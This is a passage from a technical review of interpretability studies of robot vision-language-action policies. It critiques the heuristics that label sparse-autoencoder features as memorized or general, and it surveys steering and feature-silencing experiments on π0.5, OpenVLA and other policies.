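If coverage is a guide to generality, the LIBERO formula classifies only the last feature correctly. It classifies the first as memorized, even though that feature fires briefly in every episode. The constant, onset and coverage terms add up to −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, and coverage is already at its maximum, so only a strong peak of about 1 could make up the difference. The formula classifies the feature that fires three times in only one episode as general, because its three onsets contribute 5.67, which outweighs the constant.

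The DROID formula labels three of the four correctly because it gives more weight to coverage. It still labels the three bursts in a single episode as general.

The autoencoder could easily create such a feature. If other features push the last feature in the table out of the top 100 for one timestep on two occasions, it has three onsets and a relative run length of about a third. Its LIBERO score rises from 0.07 to 0.80 and its DROID score from 0.11 to 0.53. Two gaps of a single timestep therefore move a feature that is on for almost all of one episode from "memorized" to "general". Swann and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of onset counts for rare features, so we don't know how often this happens in the real feature lists.

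The example also shows that onset count and run length partly measure the same thing. If a feature has o active periods in an episode of T timesteps, their average length is at most T / o, so the relative run length is at most 1 / o. This limit is 0.5 with two onsets and 0.25 with four. Across many episodes, the limit is the average of 1 / o. A feature with one onset in half of its episodes and three in the other half has an average onset count of 2, but its relative run length can reach 0.67.

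Features that fire for long stretches therefore have few onsets, which is the main reason the LIBERO formula penalizes them. But a feature with only one onset may be on for the whole episode or for half a second, and the LIBERO formula gives both almost the same score. In the heuristic, a "burst" is both brief and repeated, but the formula mostly rewards repetition.

### Two features that Swann and colleagues count as failures

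Swann and colleagues report two features that look general on inspection but that their classifiers label memorized. F1939, from LIBERO, is active only in the first 20 timesteps of an episode, whatever the scene or task. They think it represents the arm's home position, where every LIBERO episode starts. It has an onset count of 1.00, a coverage of 0.732, a mean peak of 0.037 and a relative run length of 0.127:

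z = −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.32 + 0.02 − 0.05 = −1.02

This gives a score of 0.27. Anyone sorting by eye would have called F1939 a burst, since it is short and coincides with a recognizable state, but its score is low because that state occurs only once. If the arm also returned home at the end of each episode, F1939 would have two onsets and a score of about 0.70, even though the policy would represent the home position the same way.

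F1939 also shows that a general feature need not be a skill. It represents a state of the robot, being in the home position, and a policy that only replayed old trajectories could represent that state too.

F1381, from DROID, is the feature for grasping lids. It fires in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid" and in 336 others. Swann and colleagues explain that some of those, such as a request to open a pot, also involve grasping a lid. They do not say how many, so it is hard to tell how selective the feature is. Its onset count is 1.00, its coverage 0.226, its mean peak 0.065 and its relative run length 0.990:

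z = −1.78 + 0.74 + 0.53 + 0.02 − 1.03 = −1.51

F1381 scores 0.18. No grasp lasts for 99 percent of an episode, so the feature probably tracks something longer-lasting, such as a visible lid or a task that involves one. That would make it a sustained general feature. Its long run explains only part of the low score. With a run length of 0.1, the score would be 0.36, which is still on the memorized side because lids are uncommon in the dataset.

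Both mean peaks are below 0.1, the stated threshold for an onset. At most 37 percent of the episodes in which F1939 fires could have a peak that high, yet its published onset count is exactly 1.00. Swann and colleagues may have used a lower threshold for these numbers or rescaled the activations first.

They trace both failures to the labelled sample, in which general features mostly had several onsets, and suggest two remedies. One is to adjust coverage for the diversity of the dataset. A simple version would count only the episodes where the relevant event occurs. This would raise F1381's coverage from 0.226 to 116 / 135, or 0.86, and its score to 0.495, just short of the boundary. F1939 would still be classified as memorized even with full coverage, with a score of about 0.37. Refitting the formula might correct both classifications, but the coverage adjustment requires knowing what a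 feature responds to before measuring how general it is.

The other remedy, which looks more promising, is a new statistic for how consistently a feature responds across different scenes, regardless of how often it fires. F1381 responds to metal, glass, plastic and paper lids in different places, and F1939 responds to the same pose in every environment. Such a statistic would measure specificity directly, without using timing.

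### A skill should stay on while it runs

F1939 and F1381 could still be exceptions to a sound rule. The standard theory of reusable skills in reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, suggests that the rule itself is incomplete. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a skill that extends over time an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
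- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

One of their examples is opening a door. The option is available when there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. Once the agent has chosen an option, its next action depends on both the current state and that option, so something must indicate the active option at every timestep until it ends. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the active option as part of the agent's own state.

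A unit that represents "opening a door" should stay on for as long as the robot is opening it. Units for starting or ending an option, or for single steps such as grasping the knob, would naturally fire in bursts. If the robot opens a door for 5 seconds of a 19-second episode, the relative run length of the option's unit is 0.26. Trimming the recording to 6 seconds raises that to 0.83, even though the skill is equally reusable in both recordings.

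Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, built a system in which both kinds of signal appear. They trained a network to predict the actions of agents that visit coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. They then froze it and added a second network that steers it through an internal code z, updated at each timestep:

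zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ is a proposed new code, and β is a switch between 0 and 1. The agent keeps its old code when β is near 0 and replaces it with z̃ when β is near 1. After training, β stayed close to 0 while the agent headed for one location and jumped towards 1 when the target changed. The code for a target such as "go to blue" was therefore sustained, while the switch signal came in bursts. The codes also worked in new layouts, and with further training the agent used them to complete longer sequences of targets in orders it had never seen. The robot features above lack such a behavioural test of reuse.

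The equation makes it easy to hold a code, so this experiment doesn't show that an ordinary robot policy would develop sustained skill features unaided. The experiment also gives the heuristic some support. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together from the start, the code usually switched once, at the beginning, and then stayed the same for the rest of the sequence. Agents built on those codes almost never succeeded. In a task with several parts, a code that never changes has failed to separate the parts. Firing that lasts for one skill has different implications from firing that lasts through several, but relative run length cannot distinguish them without a record of when each skill begins and ends.

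### Sustained firing without memory

An agent that follows an option in the full sense has to remember which one it chose. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs keep no record of the past, so at every timestep they have to work out again what they are doing. If the gripper holds an object and the instruction hasn't changed, that is often enough to tell that the robot should keep carrying the object.

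A memorized trajectory would be stored in the network's weights, which training fixed before the episode began. This differs from memory of earlier events in the episode, which sustained firing suggests but a policy that sees only the present cannot have. When a feature in such a policy stays on for 200 timesteps, the network computes it again at each step and gets a similar result because the input is similar.

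Neither the policy nor the autoencoder uses the previous frame, so a feature's onset count and run length depend on what the feature detects and the order of events in front of the camera. Suppose a grasping feature has two bursts of eight timesteps each in an episode of 162. If someone feeds the same frames to the unchanged policy in random order, each frame still produces the same PaliGemma features. But the 16 active timesteps are scattered, and the expected onset count rises from 2 to about 15.

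Even in policies that receive earlier frames, sustained firing is not necessarily stored memory. *PRESENT BUT NOT REMEMBERED* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied three policies whose input includes past images. In Octo-Small, which sees two frames at a time, Liao and Cao could predict the previous scene from the network's activations with an R² of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. After they removed everything that the current frame revealed, the figure fell to 0.02. The other two policies also held almost no information that was unique to the past. Liao and Cao tested only for the contents of earlier frames, so a policy might still keep track of something more abstract, such as its progress through the task.

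The choice of autoencoder can also change the timing. Grant and colleagues trained some of theirs with an extra objective concerning neighbouring timesteps. The similarity between features at consecutive timesteps rose from 0.86 to 0.997, where 1 means identical, while the reconstruction still captured at least 97 percent of the variance in π0.5 and two other policies. The features had become almost constant, though the policies had not changed. Success rates dropped when the policies ran on these reconstructions, so the near-constant features had lost information that the robot needed. Someone who saw only the features' timing could have taken them for signs of memorization.

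## The same statistics on other robot policies and training runs

Swann and colleagues also followed a single policy through training, which keeps the architecture and the recordings the same. They measured π0.5's features after 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 steps of fine-tuning on DROID. As training went on, features appeared in fewer episodes (lower episode coverage) and stayed on longer (higher relative run length). The researchers interpret this as a loss of generality. The base model had learned from more than 10,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot, and fine-tuning seemed to make it forget some of what it had learned.

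A version trained with knowledge insulation reversed the trend. Normally, training adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the predicted movements, including the vision-language model that learned from web images and text. Knowledge insulation stops these adjustments at the boundary between the action expert and the vision-language model. The vision-language model still learns about the robot, but by predicting movements as tokens.

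The differences are very small. The median generality score was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. With knowledge insulation it was 0.206. In the DROID formula, the drop from 0.190 to 0.179 lowers z by 0.07, the same effect as a fall in coverage of 3 percentage points alone. The insulated version's z is 0.17 above the lowest value, equivalent to 7 points of coverage. Most of the decline happened before 30,000 steps, and the typical feature counts as memorized in all five versions. Swann and colleagues call the shifts subtle and say the evidence only weakly supports using the statistics to track generality. They give one median per version, so it is hard to know whether training a second autoencoder from a different random start would have changed the order. The changes in coverage and run length are also not independent evidence, because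 TopK links the two.

The median scores behind the knowledge insulation result come from layer 5 of PaliGemma, in the part of the network that insulation protects. They may show that this layer changed less during fine-tuning, which wouldn't necessarily make the robot's movements more general. Swann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that insulation improves generalization, but they report no trials of these versions in new scenes. Insulation also leaves most features classified as memorized. Physical Intelligence used it for both π0.5 policies in the main results, including the DROID policy, in which about 95 percent of features were classified as memorized.

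### Seven policies and three labels

In *Beyond Task Success* (June 2026), Mai, Zhu and Do applied the four statistics to seven policies. Three are VLAs (π0, π0.5 and X-VLA), and four are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Cosmos Policy predicts future scenes and actions together, while LingBot-VA generates a future scene first and derives the actions from it. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict the future only during training.

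Mai and colleagues added three statistics about the future:

- **Future consistency** measures how closely a feature's direction matches the network's activations at later timesteps, using cosine similarity. Moments when the feature is stronger count for more.
- **Horizon stability** is the probability that a feature that is on now will also be on a given number of timesteps later, averaged over several such gaps.
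- **Action predictiveness** is the share of the variation in upcoming movements that a straight-line fit to the feature's current strength explains (R²).

Horizon stability, another measure of timing, is the average probability that a feature that is on will still be on one, two and three timesteps later. The made-up feature from the earlier example is on at timesteps 5 to 8 and 15 to 16. Of these six timesteps, four are followed by the feature being on one timestep later, two by it being on two later, and one by it being on three later, for an average of 0.39. A feature that never switches off scores 1. Some of the published averages must be wrong or use another definition, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the averages given for FastWAM and X-VLA are 23.3 and 27.6.

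Mai and colleagues sort features into three types. A memorized feature is active only for a few episodes, layouts, objects or fragments of a trajectory. A reactive feature responds to the current state or phase of the task in many episodes, and a predictive feature carries evidence about a later state or action. Unlike the labelling rule of Swann and colleagues, their definition of a memorized feature doesn't require sustained firing, which removes some of the circularity, although the labellers still looked at all seven statistics.

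They inspected 45 features from each policy, 315 in total, and labelled 105 memorized, 102 reactive and 18 predictive. The other 90 were uncertain or fell between categories. Each policy had 15 memorized features, and none of the VLAs had a predictive one. The LIBERO classifier was trained on 222 of these features and predicted 90.5 percent of labels correctly in cross-validation. A second classifier, for the simulated two-armed robots in the RoboTwin benchmark, reached 93.8 percent on 96 features.

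The table shows the LIBERO results. It averages coverage and run length over all of a policy's active features, but lists separate memorized shares for features from its visual activations and features from its action activations.

| Policy | Task success | Episode coverage | Relative run length | Memorized, visual | Memorized, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.0% | 0.012 | 0.108 | 83.7% | 84.9% |
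| LingBot-VA | 98.0% | 0.932 | 0.468 | 10.3% | 30.1% |
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.342 | 0.195 | 25.2% | 75.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.108 | 0.367 | 76.0% | 2.2% |
| π0 | 66.9% | 0.136 | 0.584 | 67.4% | 52.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 0.125 | 0.120 | 64.1% | 44.4% |
| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.170 | 0.203 | 99.4% | 36.5% |

### Why the shares disagree

For π0.5 on LIBERO, Swann and colleagues found a memorized share of about 97 percent, against 64.1 percent here. The two studies differ in nearly every step:

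| | Swann and colleagues | *Beyond Task Success* |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1,693 training demonstrations | 2,000 attempts by the policy itself |
| Layers | PaliGemma 0, 5, 11 and 17 | The last or nearly the last layer |
| Features | 2,048 per layer | About 8,200 visual features, of which 38% never fired |
| Labelled examples | 30 from one layer | 222 from seven policies |
| Classifier inputs | Four statistics, raw values | Seven statistics, standardized |
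| Criteria for "memorized" | Rare, sustained, at most two scenes | Rare, with any timing |

The statistics could depend heavily on the layer. Jin and colleagues scored features against independently identified events and found that high scores were concentrated in a few features in PaliGemma but spread over many in the action expert.

The classifier probably contributes to the gap too. The average π0.5 feature in *Beyond Task Success* has 1.298 onsets, a coverage of 0.125 and a relative run length of 0.120. There is no published average for peak activation. Without that term, the LIBERO formula of Swann and colleagues gives z = −4.20 + 2.45 + 0.23 − 0.04 = −1.56, a score of 0.17. The average peak would have to be about 3 for this feature to count as general. A calculation for an average feature doesn't show how the whole list would split, but the formula could account for a large part of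 the gap even if the features were much the same.

X-VLA has the highest memorized share, with all but about 12 of its 2,028 active visual features classified as memorized, yet it completes 95.8 percent of tasks. The label could still be right, because a memorized movement can succeed in LIBERO's familiar scenes. Only 36.5 percent of X-VLA's action features count as memorized, so a single share for the whole policy would hide a large difference between its parts.

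LingBot-VA's 10.3 percent is hard to compare with the other figures. Mai and colleagues tested it on only ten of the 40 LIBERO tasks, because the released version covers only those. A feature tied to one task appears in 10 percent of episodes when there are ten tasks and in 2.5 percent when there are 40, so testing on fewer tasks raises the feature's coverage without making it more general.

LingBot-VA's features also don't seem to be sparse. Mai and colleagues report an average active fraction of 0.634 for LingBot-VA and 0.037 for π0.5. If this is the share of timesteps a feature is on, LingBot-VA has on average about 5,400 of its 8,508 active features on at once, while π0.5 has about 200 of 5,330. Features that are on most of the time in almost every episode will have high coverage whatever they represent.

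On RoboTwin, which has 50 tasks, LingBot-VA's memorized share for visual features rises to 70.3 percent. FastWAM's rises from 25.2 to 71.0 percent and π0.5's from 64.1 to 95.5 percent. Swann and colleagues found the opposite when they moved from LIBERO to the more varied DROID recordings. The RoboTwin results come from differently trained policies and a refitted classifier, so the increase is weak evidence on whether varied training data reduces memorization, but it does show that a greater variety of tasks does not reliably lower the memorized share.

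Failed attempts may also have affected the timing on RoboTwin. π0.5 succeeded in 44.3 percent of episodes there, and in 95.3 percent of its failures the arm barely moved. When the arm stops, the camera images stop changing, and features stay on or off for as long as the robot is stuck. The policy's average run length was 0.242 on RoboTwin, twice its value on LIBERO.

### Long runs in the second classifier

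Across the seven policies, longer average runs do not correspond to a higher memorized share. Cosmos Policy has the shortest average run length but the second-highest memorized share among visual features, while LingBot-VA has the second-longest runs and the lowest share. Coverage is more closely related to the memorized share, since the two policies with the highest coverage have the two lowest shares.

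A typical Cosmos feature appears in 1.2 percent of episodes, or about 24 of 2,000, equal to about half the number of attempts at a single task. In those episodes, it turns on once and stays on for about a tenth of the episode. Mai and colleagues' example of a memorized feature, f1701 from Cosmos Policy, fires briefly around when the robot puts an object down, in only one of the two rollouts they show. It would look like a skill by timing alone, but they call it memorized because of its narrow spread.

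The classifier's coefficients also show that run length matters much less than coverage in distinguishing "memorized" from "reactive". Each label has its own set of coefficients, which are comparable because the inputs are standardized. On LIBERO, the run-length coefficient is −0.33 for memorized, −0.43 for reactive and +0.76 for predictive. Longer runs raise the probability of the predictive label most. They also make "memorized" slightly more likely relative to "reactive", by a difference of 0.10 per standard deviation. The corresponding differences for coverage and action predictiveness are 1.41 and 1.88, both in favour of "reactive". On RoboTwin, the difference is 0.46 for run length and 2.19 for coverage.

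The link between long runs and prediction is partly circular, since the labellers counted persistence over time as evidence that a feature was predictive. Future consistency has a similar weakness, because a feature that responds to a kitchen will match the network's later activations as long as the kitchen is still there. Mai and colleagues tested the statistic by reversing the order of timesteps. This should have lowered a score that depends on anticipating the future, but it made little difference. They conclude that the labels are weak, probabilistic annotations and that the results show associations, not causes. The same sustained scene feature could therefore count as memorized in one study and predictive in the other.

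### Reading each token separately

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high memorized shares partly to averaging over tokens, and they trained their autoencoders separately on image patches, words and action tokens. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 percent of the times the feature fired. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. The feature also had to fire in at least five of those episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one. These criteria mainly test what a feature means and how widely it fires across episodes, and they don't limit how long it stays on.

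Many feature names passed the test, and on OpenVLA some held even on a task not used to train the autoencoder or choose the names. For π0.5 in LIBERO, feature names for 42 to 53 concepts per task still held when the objects were in new positions. This is a narrower test than using a new scene or task would be, because each π0.5 result comes from repeated attempts at one task.

These results show that general features exist, but they don't give a memorized share to compare with the 97 percent. On a real robot that placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, at most 150 of the 8,192 features (1.8 percent) in π0.5's vision-language model kept a name. The rest are not necessarily memorized, since a feature may represent something missing from the list of concepts. Ahmed and colleagues changed the number of features, the training objective and the naming procedure as well as the treatment of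 tokens, so it is hard to say how much averaging contributed.

Swann and colleagues had less success with their own per-token autoencoders, finding fewer than ten general features per layer. The words that activated these most strongly were often "the" or "and". One exception, F225, shows that even a feature that responds only to words can fire in bursts. It responds to nouns in the instruction, such as "pot", but not to verbs or camera images, and its activity peaks when the wrist camera is above the pot. The instruction stays the same throughout the episode, so the change must come from visual information that reaches the word tokens inside the network.

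With separate tokens, researchers must also decide when a feature counts as on. Ahmed and colleagues count it as on if it fires at any position. A feature that fired at random on one image patch in a thousand would then count as on at 54 percent of timesteps, given 768 patches. Averaging the patches first would make those isolated responses very weak. The same activity can therefore appear as long periods of firing under the first method and almost none under the second.

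The effect of averaging on behaviour also varies between policies. Grant and colleagues, who saw π0.5 fail almost completely when it ran on averaged action tokens, made the same comparison on other policies. Averaging reduced success from 80 to 7 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous movements. This collapse disappeared when they used the reconstruction to adjust the original activations instead of replacing them. Averaging made almost no difference for SmolVLA and raised success from 51 to 80 percent for X-VLA.

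### Features that accompany success and failure

Timing can be useful even when it doesn't distinguish skills from memories. Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to build an alarm for failing robots. The alarm tracks the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which each feature was on, and how often the feature switched on or off in the last 16. Removing this history lowered the alarm's AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on two LIBERO suites. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success.

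In one failed episode, the arm hovered above the table while a feature for moving down repeatedly switched on and off. Each switch would add to the onset count and so push the feature towards the general label, even though the robot was failing to complete its movement.

Sustained firing can also accompany failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026), Rogers, Lin and Brown recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten LIBERO tasks, and 51.6 percent of the attempts succeeded. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on layer 0, averaging over image patches. For each feature, they found the 30 attempts with the highest average activation over any 40 timesteps and counted how many had succeeded.

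Feature 480's top 30 attempts came from four different tasks and included one success. In the failures where the feature was strongest, its activation rose sharply and stayed high while the robot remained almost still near the object it was supposed to move. Because the feature responds in four tasks, it is unlikely to be a memory of one training scene. It more probably reflects being stuck, which lasts until time runs out. The feature is sustained and has a fairly broad spread, but it is also associated with failure, so the policy's poor performance would not be evidence that the feature is memorized.

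Three other features that Rogers and colleagues link to failure are less informative. Each also had one success in 30 attempts, but all 30 came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, which OpenVLA completes only 12 percent of the time. Thirty random attempts at that task would include at most one success about 11 percent of the time. Among more than two thousand features, some would probably reach this result just by responding to the moka pots.

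*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also sorts features by outcome. It tracks their activations through each attempt and compares clean successes with failures that involve "state hallucination", a mismatch between the policy's internal picture and the actual scene. The resulting categories don't distinguish features that fire in bursts from those that fire for long periods.

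Rogers and colleagues regard their features as markers of success or failure rather than causes. They also found that a feature's meaning can change with the task. In a microwave task, feature 480 was active while the robot held a mug near the open door, and their automatic description classed this as ordinary progress.

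## Experiments that change a robot policy's internal activations

A feature that fires at every grasp may help to cause the grasp, or it may only respond to the gripper closing. Recordings can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers change the feature while the robot is working and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. If the timing heuristic is right, changing a bursty feature should affect the same kind of action in many tasks, while changing a sustained, scene-specific feature should trigger or disrupt one learned movement.

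### Adding a feature while the robot works

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 on LIBERO tasks by adding a feature's direction to the activations in layer 5 of PaliGemma:

y′ = y + αv

Here y is the original activation, v is the feature's direction, and α is the steering strength. Every token received the same addition from the tenth timestep to the end of the episode. The experiments covered two general features, on three tasks each.

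With F128, which normally fires before a grasp, the arm approached the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. With F1902, which normally fires while the arm carries something, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it out of the way.

Both results fit what the features seem to represent, but they provide little evidence about timing. Steering keeps the added signal on the whole time, regardless of when the feature normally fires. The hovering arm suggests that the policy starts a grasp only once the F128 signal has faded. But a feature with the same direction and a different firing pattern would have produced the same hovering.

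Some memorized features pushed the arm in a particular direction, while others seemed to make it replay memorized behaviour. Swann and colleagues don't report how often each happened. They found that many features with a clear meaning had little effect, or an unpredictable one. They suggest that later stages of the network may transform the added signal in complicated ways, or that these features predict behaviour without causing it. A feature that activates in a clean burst at every grasp therefore doesn't necessarily control grasping.

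The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Swann and colleagues steered with ten random features from each layer and measured how far the arm moved off course. The first layer of the action expert had the largest effect, and PaliGemma layers had smaller effects than action-expert layers at the same depth. Layer 17 of PaliGemma had no effect because π0.5 discards its output before it reaches the action expert, as Jin and colleagues explain. Swann and colleagues include this layer in their totals of memorized features, even though its features cannot influence the robot's movements.

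Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions, since pushing a policy's activations far enough in any direction changes its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) found activation directions in π0 and OpenVLA linked to how fast and which way a robot moves, and used them to steer simulated and real robots. Jin and colleagues tried the method on a real robot running π0.5, using directions associated with "red" and "yellow" to influence which pile of chips it approached. Over ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those of random directions, and changing the instruction worked better. Swann and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random directions for F128 and F1902, although a random push would be unlikely to make the arm hover over the right object in three different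 tasks.

According to Grant and colleagues, a later version of the study by Swann and colleagues used features to steer which object a real robot picked when given no instruction. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used simple linear readouts of π0.5's activations, instead of an autoencoder, to change its grasp and choice of object (*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

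### Defining events by the arm's path

Jin and colleagues tested timing more directly. They ranked features by when they fire, removed the top ones, and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

Events were defined using only the arm's path, so that the definition would not depend on the features themselves. An algorithm called Automatic Waypoint Extraction finds the fewest points on the path that can be joined by straight lines while staying within a fixed distance of the arm's actual position at every timestep. These points, called keyframes, mark where the arm changes direction or speed. The shorter LIBERO tasks have about four keyframes per attempt, and the longer ones have six or seven.

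Jin and colleagues then grouped keyframes from different attempts at the same task if they had similar camera images, arm and gripper positions, and progress through the task. They kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the attempts, which left 173 recurring events for OpenVLA and 172 for π0.5. The method misses events that don't affect the arm's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

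They ranked the features in four ways:

- **Event-aligned:** how sharply the activation changes within five timesteps of an event.
- **Window-mean:** the average activation within five timesteps of an event.
- **Task-mean:** the average activation over all timesteps.
- **Random:** a random draw from the features that fire at least once and that the other rankings did not select.

The event-aligned score compares the activation around a keyframe with three templates: a peak, a step up and a step down. For a keyframe at time t and a template q, the score is

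s = max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ))

where z is the activation and the sum runs over the offsets δ from −5 to 5. Jin and colleagues centre each template on zero, so that constant activity scores nothing. They average the scores within each attempt, keep the best template, and average again over attempts and events.

This score can be high even for a feature that stays active after the keyframe. By the published formula, a feature that switches from 0 to 1 at the keyframe and stays on scores 1.65, while one that is at 1 for only three timesteps around the keyframe scores 1.16. A feature for "the gripper is holding something" could therefore rank highly. Because the ranking favors features that change at events, it suits skills that last for a while better than onset count or relative run length does.

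A high task-mean score isn't a sign of memorization either, because Jin and colleagues averaged over suites of ten tasks. A feature confined to one task would rank low even if it stayed on throughout. The experiment therefore compares event-related and long-lasting activity mostly among features that many tasks share, and leaves the rare features labelled memorized largely untested.

### Silencing one feature at a time

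Jin and colleagues silenced a feature by subtracting only its contribution from the activation. Unlike the steering above, this leaves the activation unchanged when the feature is off. They silenced the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time, with five attempts per task. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Policy and layer | Normal success | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
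|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
| π0.5 action expert, 11 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |
| π0.5 PaliGemma, 0 | 96.8% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
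| π0.5 PaliGemma, 5 | 96.8% | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| π0.5 PaliGemma, 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 PaliGemma, 16 | 96.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity predicted how much damage silencing it would do. Silencing event-aligned features did more than four times as much damage as silencing task-long ones, and silencing random features did none. The amount of activity removed cannot explain the difference, because the task-mean ranking used to choose the task-long features picks those with the most activity. Nearly all of the damage from silencing event-aligned features came from the top three.

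The effect on OpenVLA depended on silencing the features completely. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues reduced one event-aligned feature per task to 60 percent of its strength, and success stayed at about 72 percent. The autoencoder for this layer is also a poor substitute for the original activations. When the policy ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions, success fell from 68.0 to 34.8 percent.

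The results differ in the action expert of π0.5. Silencing a top feature from any of the three scored rankings made the robot fail almost every time, which left little room for differences between the rankings. Only layer 17 shows a clear gap, and there the order is reversed. The robot succeeded in 15.2 percent of attempts with an event-aligned feature silenced, but never with a task-long one silenced.

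In PaliGemma, silencing single features had almost no effect. This matters for the heuristic because the named features and classifiers of Swann and colleagues come from layer 5 of PaliGemma, though from a different autoencoder. The layer does matter, since success fell by 9 to 18 points, depending on the suite, when Jin and colleagues silenced 16 random active features in it at once. The policy probably has enough overlapping information to work without any single feature. Removing a feature shows whether the policy needs it, while adding one, as with F128, shows what the policy does when the signal is stronger than usual.

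Grant and colleagues found similar redundancy in other policies. Silencing a single feature had no effect on success in 28 to 92 percent of the concept-task pairs they tried, depending on the policy.

### How much the rankings overlap

OpenVLA provides the best comparison because its event-aligned and task-mean rankings shared only 5 percent of their top features, or one of 20 across the four suites. The window-mean and task-mean rankings shared 95 percent. Features that are strong near events are therefore mostly strong throughout the task, while the features that change most at events are different ones.

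In π0.5, the event-aligned and task-mean rankings shared 44 percent of their top features in the action expert and 52 percent in PaliGemma. A feature can be strongly active for a whole episode and still rise and fall sharply at each grasp, so it can be both sustained and bursty. The overlap also makes the two columns for π0.5 less informative, since they partly describe the same features.

Some of the drop in π0.5's success rate comes from disturbing the action expert at all, whichever direction is changed. When Jin and colleagues reduced one event-aligned feature in layer 17 to 60 percent of its strength, success fell from 99.0 to 77.0 percent. Equally large changes along directions that did not come from the autoencoder lowered it to between 79.5 and 90.5 percent. Changing the selected feature lowered success the most, but only by 2.5 points more than the most harmful of the other directions.

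The feature rankings also depend on the autoencoder. When Jin and colleagues trained new autoencoders from different random starts, at most two of the top five event-aligned features matched. Silencing the top features in layer 17 of the action expert still lowered success by 67 to 89 points each time, so the effect is more reproducible than the list of top features.

### Silencing a feature for part of an episode

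If a feature matters because of what happens at a particular event, its effect should depend on when it is silenced. Jin and colleagues tested this with event-aligned features in layer 17 of the action expert, using 12 tasks with 15 starting positions each. The unmodified policy succeeded from all of these starting positions.

| When the feature was silenced | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 timesteps before completion | 83.9% |
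| Last 30 timesteps before completion | 71.1% |
| 30 earlier timesteps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| Whole attempt | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 timesteps | 91.7% |

Timing clearly affects the result, but silencing the feature during the 30 earlier timesteps when it was most active did much less damage than silencing it throughout. The feature was probably useful for much of the attempt, even though its ranking was based on brief windows around events. Jin and colleagues suggest the difference could also arise because a continuous disturbance builds up and takes the robot into situations it rarely meets. In two of the 12 tasks, the robot succeeded every time even with the feature silenced throughout.

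Grant and colleagues found that silencing features early in an episode lowered the success rate of GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's policy for humanoid robots, by 29.7 points, nearly as much as silencing them throughout (30.5 points). Silencing them in the middle or at the end lowered it by about 14 points. The same feature can therefore matter much more at one stage of a task than at another, which a single average such as relative run length does not capture.

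### Important features need not be transferable

Silencing the features behind a memorized trajectory would make the robot fail, just as silencing the features behind a real grasping skill would, so both sets of features would look equally important. Because the silencing experiments used tasks from training, a large drop in performance shows that the policy uses a feature, but not that the feature would help in a new kitchen.

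Jin and colleagues came closer to testing reuse by silencing the same features on more than one task. For each policy, they sampled 30 events from the longer LIBERO tasks, took the highest-scoring feature for each event, and silenced it on both the task that contained the event and a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In the action expert of π0.5, they reduced the features to 70 percent of their strength to avoid total failure, and success fell by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 on the other.

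Jin and colleagues infer that many of these features contribute to actions shared across tasks, such as reaching and grasping. The result counts against the idea that each feature belongs to one memorized task, but a feature needed for any controlled movement would give the same result. In one failure they show, silencing an action-expert feature made the arm unstable until time ran out, which looks more like a general loss of control than a missing skill.

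Both tasks in each comparison also came from the training data. A test of transferability would silence the same feature in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. If the feature supports a reusable skill, silencing it should worsen the robot's performance in both. If it supports only a memorized trajectory, performance should drop mainly in the familiar scene, and might improve in the unfamiliar one because the arm no longer goes to the wrong place.

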